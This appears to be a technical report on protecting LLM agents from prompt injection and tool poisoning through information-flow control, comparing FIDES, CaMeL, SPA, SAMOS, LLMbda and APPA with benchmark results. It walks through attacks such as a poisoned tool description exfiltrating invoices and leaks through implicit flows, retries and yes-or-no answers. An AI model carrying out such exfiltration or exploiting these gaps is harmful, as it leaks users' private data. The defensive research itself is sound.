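| Signal | What it may indicate | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A changed tool description | Someone has added an instruction since the last review | The maintainer has improved the wording |
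| A new external endpoint | The agent is sending data to an attacker's server | The user has asked about an unfamiliar site |
| Expanded parameters | A call contains more data than the tool usually receives | The task is larger than usual |

In the invoice scenario, the first and third signals would have appeared, but not the second, because the data went to a server the company had already approved. Unusual database queries, another of Microsoft's signals, could have revealed that the agent read 30 invoices to answer a question about one supplier.

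These signals require a record of normal behaviour. A new agent has none, and an agent that does many different jobs may have no stable pattern. If a tool was malicious from its first day, its thefts would be part of that record. Microsoft's monitoring service, Sentinel, can compare a server's activity with the agent's behaviour, but only if the company has set up the server to log its activity and send the logs to Sentinel.

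If an agent sends a secret in pieces, checking a single request may not reveal the leak. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests across a session and limiting how many an agent can make. They also recommend tracking which inputs influenced each tool call, a method that would not depend on recognising the data.

### What an investigator needs afterwards

If nobody notices a leak at the time, logs may be the only way to find out what happened. The comparison of seven applications recommends recording every tool registration and every call with its full parameters and results. The leaks described so far suggest what else an investigator would need:

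| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the tool's definition contain at the time? | Every version of the description and schema, with dates |
| Where did the instruction come from? | The prompts, documents and tool results in the context |
| What did the agent send? | The complete arguments, with the time, user and session |
| What did the user approve? | The text in the dialog and the call that followed |
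| Where did the data go? | The full address of each request, including redirects |
| Did the tool's code add anything? | Email or network logs kept outside the agent |

The agent's own summary cannot replace these records, because the injected instructions may tell it to omit the leak. A list of tool names is not enough either, because the evidence of a shadowing attack is in a trusted tool's arguments and another tool's description.

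Approval records matter because the executed call can differ from the approved one. Kodathala and colleagues checked eight systems for this and found four in which something could change the call after approval. By their reading, none of the ten systems they audited produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. An investigator would therefore have to trust records from a system that may have been compromised.

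Complete logs create another collection of private data. Yan and colleagues found 1,110 servers that wrote credentials to logs or the screen, which shows how easily this happens by accident. Because of the flaw in OpenAI's log viewer, investigating an alert caused the leak. Companies can reduce the risk by removing credentials before storage, limiting who can read the logs, and displaying entries as plain text. But removing private details from the arguments also removes evidence of what an attacker took. One compromise is to keep the full arguments in a separate store with stricter access and a short retention period.

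Little public evidence shows how well these detection methods work outside a laboratory. Microsoft says tool-poisoning techniques appeared in 2026 but does not explain how anyone detected them. The clearest real case is still the email-copying package `postmark-mcp`, which Koi reported eight days after the malicious version appeared.

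## Information-flow control: tracking data to the tool call

Lan and colleagues advised developers to track which inputs influenced each tool call, an old method called information-flow control. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives, carries the label along as the data moves, and checks it wherever data could leave. Because the software checks labels instead of searching the outgoing text for secrets, and an encoded or paraphrased secret keeps its label, disguising the text doesn't help the attacker.

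### Labels and how they combine

Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gave the field its basic structure. Every value has a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where data may flow. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. When a program combines two values, the result's label is the join of their labels, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. The labels form a lattice, so every pair has a join.

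*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies two classic information-flow models to agents, Bell-LaPadula to protect secrecy and Biba to protect integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data.

| | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Public ⊑ secret | Trusted ⊑ untrusted |
| Label when both kinds combine | Secret | Untrusted |
| What the rule forbids | Secret data reaching a public place | Untrusted data influencing an action that needs trusted input |
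| Attack it addresses | Data theft | Prompt injection |

Two levels of secrecy are too crude for most offices, where a document may be suitable for one colleague but not another. A label can instead list the people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a salary table, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a project plan. Then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. The system would not send Dev the summary even if it contained nothing about salaries, because the label depends only on which documents went into the summary.

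Each sink, such as a tool-call argument, has a policy that specifies which labels it accepts.

### Noninterference

The strongest standard guarantee in this field is noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs must not change anything an outsider can observe.

Suppose two mailboxes are identical except for one private email, which mentions a salary of £40,000 in one mailbox and £90,000 in the other. An agent carries out the same task in each. If noninterference holds, an attacker's server receives the same requests in both cases and learns nothing about the salary. Language models vary from run to run, so "the same" here means equally probable. Let p be the public inputs, s and s′ any two versions of the secret inputs, and o anything the outsider might observe. Then

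Pr[o | p, s] = Pr[o | p, s′]

Measured in bits, as for covert channels, the capacity from the secret to the outsider is zero.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) states the property for any label n, requiring that a result labelled n depend only on inputs labelled n or lower. This also covers integrity. If s and s′ are two versions of the untrusted inputs and o is an action that requires trust, the equation means that injected text cannot affect the action. As in most work in the field, the guarantee does not cover whether the program finishes, which may depend on the secret.

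Practical agents usually have weaker guarantees. FIDES, a Microsoft system from 2025, is designed to guarantee explicit secrecy, which covers data that reaches a tool-call argument but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of calls.

### Why one document affects everything a model writes

Labels are easy to track through an ordinary program. If the code adds two numbers, the sum takes the stricter label, and unrelated variables keep their own. But each word a language model writes may depend on anything in its context, so the safe approach is to give all its output the join of every label in the context.

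A single email can then restrict an entire session. Suppose a user asks an agent to read today's messages and then book a dental appointment. Some of the messages are from strangers, so reading them makes the context untrusted. A policy that requires trusted input for bookings then blocks the appointment, even though the user asked for it and no message mentions a dentist.

Researchers call this over-tainting. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes several kinds of tracking, including running the model more than once and having a model inspect the flow of information. According to the survey, a third approach, keeping data in variables, reduces over-tainting while preserving a deterministic guarantee. The model that plans the work receives only a variable's name, so the contents can't influence what it writes.

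### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern for this in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools by name.

A malicious email can still deceive the quarantined model, but it can only put a wrong value in a variable, not add a tool call. Garby and colleagues examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. In 97 of them, the attack needs a call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so the separation should generally be enough to stop it.

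In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan has to include a payment, and whoever wrote the bill can supply a false account number. Girrens and Wang point out that this attack needs no malicious instruction, since the agent makes exactly the calls the user wanted and only an argument is wrong. To stop it, the system has to track where the account number came from.

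*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a version of the pattern in which code tags every untrusted value. In the paper's example, the tags prevent any message from being sent, whatever the quarantined model does, which amounts to noninterference. But the result depends on what the attacker can see. If the attacker can see refused calls with their arguments, the arguments can reveal private data. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A company that records blocked calls therefore has to protect that log as carefully as the data.

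### FIDES step by step

FIDES combines the dual-LLM pattern with labels for secrecy and integrity. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

1. **Labelling.** The user's request starts out trusted and public. When the email tool returns its results, code around the tool labels each field. The body of an email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the sender and the recipients.
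2. **Hiding.** FIDES compares each label with the label of the planning model's context. If a field's label is stricter, FIDES puts the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other fields stay visible.
3. **Reading.** The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variables. The summary goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the context and the emails.
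4. **Calling.** The planning model writes a call to the Slack tool with the colleague's name and the name of the summary variable. It chose the tool and the recipient on the basis of the user's request alone, so both are trusted. The message itself is untrusted.
5. **Checking.** Code replaces the variable's name with its contents and compares the labels with the tool's policy. The tool runs only if the call passes.

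Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, express the last step in symbols. If ℓ is the label of the context that produced the call, and ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, the call may proceed only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i

where π_f and πᵢ are the strictest labels that the policy accepts for the tool and for each argument. They use two policies. "Trusted action" requires that the decision to make the call came from a trusted context. "Permitted flow" requires that every recipient of the data is on its list of readers. A tool with serious consequences, such as a payment, has to satisfy trusted action, while a tool that sends data out has to satisfy either one. The reason for accepting either is that a user who tells an agent to send a confidential report to somebody has presumably decided to share it, which is a form of declassification.

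The Slack call satisfies trusted action. One of the emails could still make the summary empty or misleading, but it couldn't change the recipient.

In some tasks, the planning model's next step depends on what a variable contains. For instance, it may need to create a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. FIDES lets the planning model inspect the variable, but this raises the label of its context and restricts what it can do afterwards. Alternatively, the quarantined model can inspect the variable and answer only yes or no. A one-bit answer is too short to convey an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on it.

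Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A malicious issue contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The developer has turned off the automatic hiding of untrusted text, so the model reads and follows the instruction. The framework lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private, which makes the whole context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment.

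Although the attack deceives the model completely, the secrets don't get out. However, the policy on the comment tool in this example covers only secrecy. If the issue had contained instructions to post something false using only public information, the policy would have allowed the comment.

### CaMeL step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL also uses two models, but the privileged one writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs.

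*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. The privileged model writes a three-step program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel's messages, asks the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the message to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model has to return an email address, not free text. Someone who posts a false address in the channel could therefore change the address the program uses, but couldn't add a fourth step.

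The interpreter attaches records to each value that list its sources and permitted readers. For example, the sources listed for Bob's address include the chat channel. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which are permission tokens.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities. The function returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. A strict policy for the messaging tool would deny this call, because anyone in the channel could have supplied the address. It would deny the call even if Bob had posted the address himself, since the interpreter tracks where the address came from but not whether it is correct.

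| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | One tool call at a time | A complete program, written in advance |
| Can the planning model read tool results? | Yes, but untrusted or secret ones restrict its later calls | No, apart from filtered error messages after a failed run |
| What accompanies each value | Secrecy and integrity labels | Sources and permitted readers |
| Rules | A few general policies, assigned to tools | A policy function that can be specific to a tool |
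| Mathematical proof | Explicit secrecy, for its planning loop | None comparable |

Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express rules that simple labels can't, but that its security depends on each policy being correct and complete. FIDES has fewer rules to get wrong. It is also more flexible when the next step depends on a document's contents, because its planning model can read the document and continue under tighter restrictions.

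### What AgentDojo tests

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. The version used to test FIDES has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have. Each security test combines a user task with an injection task from the same environment and puts the attacker's text in something the agent will read, such as an email, file or web page. Built-in functions then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

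AgentDojo does not come with security labels, so the FIDES evaluation added its own, marking a field as untrusted if at least one injection task used it. These labels therefore covered every place an attack could come from, which a company labelling its own data can't be sure of.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks. Tool Filter, a defence that removes tools the task doesn't need, reduced this to 20. FIDES with its policy checks turned off allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening variables and following instructions in them. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded. These counts exclude cases the researchers thought the benchmark had misjudged, such as a blocked call that it recorded as a success.

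The protection made the agent less useful, as the share of tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack shows:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | One label for the whole context, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows the effect of over-tainting. Hidden variables recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context, so the simpler system rarely blocked anything there. FIDES completed fewer of them because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

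#### Newer results for FIDES

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one exaggerate the cost. They treat a protected agent as having failed if it needs a person's approval, but let the unprotected agent do whatever it likes. Real products often ask before consequential actions. The researchers therefore made the ordinary agent request approval for every such action, while the agents with labels asked only when a call broke a policy. These are the results with o3-mini:

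| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| One label for the whole context | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more independent. FIDES completed 75.7% of the tasks with o4-mini and unlimited approvals. A later design, in which the planning model is given the policies, needed about half as many approvals as FIDES when both used o4-mini.

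Kolluri and colleagues report that no attacks succeed in this set-up, but they assume that people reject every malicious call they are asked about. By contrast, Claude Code's human testers let most dangerous commands through. Fewer requests may make people more attentive, but a refusal is weaker if a tired user can override it.

#### Results for CaMeL

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. An independent test was less favourable. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with two models:

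| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 runs | 4 of 382 runs |
| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 runs | 0 of 357 runs |

The attack figures cover only the runs that finished. With so few tasks, the 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, but the drop appeared with both models. Garby and colleagues also cite a test by another team in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on. They have a competing system, so the comparison calls for some caution.

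Separating the two models stopped nearly all of the attacks even without policies. In two of the five attacks that succeeded, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, with an option for each tool. The attacker could then control the tools through the text of the file, which the design was meant to prevent.

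CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded two successful attacks, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had written. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo counted the quotation as achieving the attacker's goal. Neither is a clear failure of flow control, though the first could still cost a user money.

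The figures don't show which of the two systems is better, because the models, policies and tasks differ. Both need extra model calls to process untrusted text. FIDES's designers acknowledge that this adds delay and token use, and say they did not optimise for either. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* considers the overhead large enough to limit the use of such methods where speed matters.

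### The invoice attack as a labelled trace

AgentDojo's attacks are in data, not in tool descriptions. According to Kolluri and colleagues, FIDES and CaMeL both assume that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so neither guarantees protection against tool poisoning. In Microsoft's invoice attack, an updated tool description makes an agent send 30 unpaid invoices to a validation server. Labels could stop this attack, depending on how the company assigns them.

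Suppose the company uses FIDES's rules but labels the server's description untrusted, because an outside developer wrote it. Girrens and Wang also assume that an attacker may control tool descriptions. The server is allowed to receive a supplier's bank details, which it needs for its work, but only the finance department is allowed to read the invoices.

| Step | Data | Integrity | Permitted readers | What happens |
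|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The updated tool description | Untrusted | Anyone | It enters the context, which becomes untrusted |
| 2 | The analyst's question | Trusted | Anyone | It enters the context, which stays untrusted |
| 3 | The supplier's bank details | Untrusted | Finance, validation server | FIDES stores them in variable A |
| 4 | The 30 invoices | Untrusted | Finance | FIDES stores them in variable B |
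| 5 | The quarantined model's summary of B | Untrusted | Finance | FIDES stores it in variable C |
| 6 | Bank-details argument, from A | Untrusted | Finance, validation server | It passes the check |
| 7 | **Additional argument, from C** | Untrusted | Finance | **The policy blocks the call** |

The bank details are untrusted even though they come from the company's own database, because the agent requested them from an untrusted context and the attacker might have influenced the request. The call therefore can't satisfy trusted action, and everything depends on permitted flow. If R is the set of recipients, here just the validation server, the policy requires

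R ⊆ readers(A) and R ⊆ readers(C)

The first condition holds, but the second does not. The result would be the same if the model encoded the summary or put it in the bank-details field, because the label is attached to the data, not the parameter. FIDES notifies the planning model that a policy blocked the call, so the model can try again with the bank details alone. If the server accepts that call, the analyst still gets an answer.

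Without the variables, the planning model would read the invoices. Everything it wrote afterwards, including the bank details, would be restricted to the finance department, and the policy would block the legitimate validation as well.

The attack succeeds if step 1 labels the description as trusted. The context then stays trusted, and the call satisfies the trusted action policy. Tools that send data out have to satisfy only one of the two policies, so the summary is sent. The company could prevent this by requiring every outgoing call to satisfy the permitted flow policy, even from a trusted context. A CaMeL policy that checked the readers of each argument would also prevent it. But users would then need another way to authorise the exceptions they want.

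The labels also have to be fine enough to separate data that different servers may receive. Microsoft's release of FIDES has three levels of secrecy: public, private and user identity. If the company labels both the bank details and the invoices private, a server that may receive one may also receive the other, so the summary isn't blocked. Labels that list the permitted readers would distinguish the two, as would a higher level for the invoices.

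### SAMOS: checking at the gateway

FIDES and CaMeL change how the agent works, which a company using somebody else's agent may be unable to do. The company can still put a check between the agent and its tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, which runs on a gateway that all MCP calls pass through. The user enters the gateway's address in the client's settings in place of the individual servers' addresses, and the agent gets all the servers' tools through the gateway.

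SAMOS labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. A developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the places it writes to. Each label is high or low. Optional labels describe what else the tool needs, such as particular folders or network addresses. The gateway keeps a label for the session and updates it after every call.

Ntousakis applies this to the attack on GitHub's MCP server, in which a malicious issue in a public repository makes the agent copy private data into that repository. When the agent lists the public issues, the session's label becomes low. The agent then reads the malicious issue and tries to open a private repository, which has a high label. The gateway blocks this because private data would enter a session that already contains public content.

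The classic rule for secrecy would allow the agent to read the private repository and block a later write to the public one. SAMOS intervenes earlier, before the private data reaches the model. But it also blocks legitimate work that involves both repositories, much like Invariant Labs' proposed limit of one repository per session. Ntousakis suggests that an agent needing both kinds of data could open a separate session for the public material.

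Labelling whole tools is a problem in this example because GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report each repository's confidentiality when reading from it, or that the developer could split the tool into a public one and a private one. Both solutions require changes to the server, which makes a gateway less convenient.

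The GitHub case is the only test of SAMOS, so nobody has measured how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it prevents. It also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, and it monitors only MCP calls, not those to an agent's built-in file reader or browser. High and low labels would not be enough in the invoice scenario, because the validation server has to receive confidential bank details. An administrator would have to let the server accept high-confidentiality data, and the gateway would then let the invoice summary through too.

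## What information-flow control misses and costs

Information-flow control can keep private data out of a tool call even after an attacker has deceived the model. But an attacker may still learn something from whether the agent makes the call, and some systems do not track this. Information-flow control also blocks some legitimate work, and somebody has to write and maintain the labels it uses.

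### Calls that depend on a secret

Suppose an agent has access to a private medical record and runs this program:

```
if the diagnosis is diabetes:
    look up the weather in London
```

If a patient's diabetes status determines whether an agent calls a weather tool with the single argument "London", a check on the argument's label would pass because "London" is public. But someone who runs the weather server and knows the program can tell whether the patient has diabetes by whether the request arrives. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret affects what the agent does without appearing in any argument. Varying the number of calls can reveal more, since an agent that makes between zero and seven identical calls can convey three bits.

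FIDES does not track implicit flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduces FIDES, argues that tracking them would be too restrictive, because once an agent had read anything secret, the system would have to forbid essentially every later call with effects an outsider could see. The paper notes that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, have the same limitation. The compromise is reasonable against an attacker who wants a whole document, but not when a single yes or no is sensitive, as in the medical example.

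Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, does track implicit flows. Its planning model writes a complete program before any tool runs, and a checker then examines it. If a step is inside a condition, the checker adds the condition's label to the step's own label. The weather lookup would therefore count as secret, and the checker would reject the program unless the weather tool is allowed to receive secrets. The planning model gets no second attempt at the same request, so it cannot keep revising a rejected program until one passes.

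CaMeL tracks some implicit flows, and would block an email sent directly inside a branch that depends on a secret. But Garby and colleagues found a gap in how it labels variables. A secret can determine whether the program changes a variable, and a later email can depend on that variable. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. Otherwise the variable stays public, and CaMeL allows the email even though the unchanged value reveals the secret.

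CaMeL has another gap in how it retries failed programs. The code that manages the retries is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. It labels every value, as well as the conversation with the model. If a secret condition would make the program add a message to a public conversation, LLMbda stops the program. Relabelling the conversation as secret would still leak the secret, because the label would change only when the condition was true.

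They proved noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof checker Lean verified the proofs. A secret may still affect whether a run finishes, but a further result limits how much this can reveal. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of what an outsider can observe under two versions of the secret. Then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ [d(μ) + d(ν)] / 2

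Here d is the probability that a run does not finish, for instance because a policy stops it. Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If 2% of runs fail to finish with one version of the secret and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 0.03. The bound applies to a single run, so an agent that restarts after each failure could leak more in total.

The proof also assumes that developers label data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. It treats tools and data sources as part of the program, but a real agent's tools are usually outside it.

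Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies enabled. But Randori enforces only some of those policies and can override some labels, so the difference does not show that a stronger proof makes an agent more useful.

### Small exceptions and repeated use

If a system never relaxed a label, its agent could do little with what it read. FIDES can make an exception for values that carry little information. Its labels can record a value's type, and types are ranked by how much information they carry, from yes-or-no values to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can therefore let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email, as in the calendar example, while rejecting free text. The same reasoning applies to secrets, because a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit.

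The limit applies to each answer, and repeated answers add up. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. FIDES's labels don't count answers, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. To bound the total, a policy would need a separate limit on the number of exceptions in a session.

Costa and colleagues left this exception out of their AgentDojo evaluation because most of the tasks did not need it, so the lack of successful attacks there does not show that the exception is safe. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer can't tell from a particular run whether an admitted value was a harmless exception or a leak.

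In LLMbda, a program has to state each exception with the `endorse` command, which marks untrusted data as trusted. By a second theorem, endorsing data cannot weaken the protection of secrets. Developers can restrict the command to a fixed list of values. This works for email categories, but the account numbers that Randori has to endorse to pay bills are too varied to list.

Without endorsement, Randori completed 62.5% of banking tasks instead of 75.0% with Qwen3.7-plus, and 54.2% instead of 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. With endorsement, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both runs, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Labels can't distinguish a false request from a real one if both come from the same source.

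### Whether the checks survive a poisoned description

FIDES and CaMeL trust tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could make the planning model write a bad plan. As in the invoice example, a check on who may read each argument can still stop the data from leaking, but a rule that accepts any call from a trusted context can't.

Some newer designs place less trust in the planning model. SPA's threat model includes malicious tool names, descriptions, schemas, code and outputs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model may propose any tool call. It checks each call against a contract that the company has registered for the tool. The paper proves that an attacker who controls the entire prompt still can't get a call past an unmet requirement, unless an approver has the authority to waive it.

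| System | What it trusts | Can the checks stop private data after a poisoned description? |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Tool descriptions and the company's policies | Yes, if the policy checks the permitted readers of every outgoing argument |
| CaMeL | Tool descriptions and the policy for each tool | Yes, if the tool's policy makes the same check |
| SPA | The company's policies, but not the descriptions | Yes, if the policy bars the tool from receiving data that secret |
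| APPA | Registered tool contracts and approvers, but not the model | Yes, unless an approver wrongly waives the requirement |
| LLMbda | The library of tools and its checks, but not the model's plan | Yes, if the library labels the data and checks the outgoing call |

These answers follow from the designs. The published tests of FIDES, CaMeL, SPA and Randori used AgentDojo, which has no poisoned descriptions.

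SPA can also hide tool descriptions from the planning model. In this mode, a model infers from the user's request which tools the task needs, the planner writes a program that uses these imagined tools, and another step matches them to real ones. About three quarters of runs failed at the matching step. Without label checks, hiding the descriptions reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 14.1%. The matching step still uses the real tools' definitions, so an attacker might be able to influence which tool it chooses.

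None of these checks protects mislabeled data. FIDES labels the user's request public by default, so a check on readers would not stop ContextLeak from copying the request into a malicious tool's arguments. The company could label requests private instead, but the agent would then need an exception to put details from them in an ordinary web search.

### When everything becomes secret

Over-tainting gets worse as a task gets longer, because labels accumulate and nothing removes them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in teams of agents that share a task. Some tool calls introduced secret data, and an agent stayed secret after any contact with it. They measured

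loss = tool calls that introduce secret data or run in a secret context ÷ all tool calls

With five agents and tasks of 20 calls, the best arrangement directly connected every pair of agents that needed to communicate. Passing messages through a central agent spread labels to more of the team. When 4 of the 20 calls introduced secret data, the loss was about 5 percentage points higher with a central agent than with the best arrangement, and about 3 points higher with a ring. Confining secret tools to a few agents reduced the loss. Using more agents did too, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

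The simulation used no language model, and the loss counts calls that a policy might block rather than calls it did block, so the simulation does not predict how many tasks would fail. But even the best arrangement could not keep labels from spreading, which supports Gregory and colleagues' conclusion that agents also need a way to lower labels.

SPA's results show the cost in completed tasks. Girrens and Wang ran AgentDojo in its original form and in a version that splits each task into several requests, so that the agent has to reuse earlier results:

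| Test | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks | Attack success, no label checks | Attack success, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the original tests, writing the whole plan in advance stopped 945 of 949 attacks. Adding label checks stopped the other four but nearly halved the share of tasks completed. Most of the lost tasks used text from an untrusted source in a call that required trusted input. So the loss comes mainly from protecting integrity, and a company concerned only with data theft might lose fewer tasks. The attacks were also a weak test of the label checks, which should matter more when an attacker supplies a plausible but false value instead of an instruction.

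The version with several requests tests a problem that most designs ignore. An agent may save a malicious invoice on Monday and use its account number on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label and later shows the planning model only a description. When the program retrieves the value, it also gets the original label. When a later request needed a stored result, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks on. Hiding the stored values from the planning model lowered task completion by only 3.4 percentage points when label checks were off. But Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks only weakly test malicious text that stays in memory until a later request.

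### Getting past a blocked call

APPA is an attempt to let an agent continue after a block. The agent can read an untrusted page in a temporary branch with its own label. The branch returns only a value in a fixed format, and the main conversation keeps its original label. A malicious page can still make the branch return a false value that fits the format, so the company has to decide whether to trust the result.

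When a policy blocks an outgoing call, APPA lists the permitted remedies, such as removing the private details or requesting approval. An approval covers one exact call and does not change any label, so an attacker can't obtain approval for a harmless message and then use it for a different one. The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested agents on AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and on simulated company workflows. They report that agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. The absence of successful attacks is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for the attacks they tried.

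According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, many defences ask the user to decide when a call violates a policy. Kolluri and colleagues found that labels can reduce the number of these requests, and APPA limits the damage from one mistaken approval, but neither ensures that a tired user reads the request. The survey also mentions work on predicting users' decisions so that agents interrupt them less often. But a model trained on careless approvals could learn to approve the same leaks.

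### Who writes the labels and policies

Labels are only as accurate as the information used to assign them. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. A company also needs a policy for each tool, and a mistake in a policy can block safe work or permit a leak.

Checking a tool call's arguments is not enough for some tools. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call, so the agent's arguments need not contain anything from the ledger. APPA can block the call before it runs because the tool's contract declares that the tool reads financial data. This works only if the contract is accurate.

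APPA lets companies add labels gradually by marking the output of an unlabelled tool as unknown. The agent can use this output until a check needs its label. A registered program must then assign one, within a limit set in advance, or the call fails. This reduces the initial work, but the company still has to register a reliable way to label each kind of data.

Another option is to enforce the rules in the database, where administrators already control access. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) presents FlowGuard, which applies the same policy to every query, whichever agent sends it. In one example, the policy prevents a public user from seeing a statistic based on fewer than three people. FlowGuard rewrites the query to count the people behind each row of the result and drop the rows with too few. An ordinary access rule can allow or deny access to a table, but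 it can't set a condition on how a query combines the rows.

FlowGuard added almost no delay to most queries in an early test with one simple policy. Older methods that record which rows contributed to each result had at least ten times the overhead. FlowGuard also lets administrators write a rule once instead of relying on every agent developer to implement it. However, it stops tracking data once the data leaves the database. If a query returns a private row that the agent is allowed to read, FlowGuard can't detect whether the agent later copies that row into an email. Summers and colleagues describe extending FlowGuard to agents and their tools as a research agenda.

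### When sharing is the purpose of the task

Some tasks require the agent to give private data to someone else. A label can record that a doctor may receive a diagnosis, but often nobody has recorded the permission in advance, or the agent is allowed to share only part of a document. Garby and colleagues cite tests in which TypeGuard, another information-flow system, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's designers observe that many of the tasks involve flows that "no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user.

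*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer requests from other people. The attackers make ordinary requests, without prompt injection or poisoned tools. In one attack, the attacker gives the agent a list of true and false statements about somebody and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the attacker learns which statements are true by seeing which ones remain, much as an implicit flow reveals a secret through the agent's choices.

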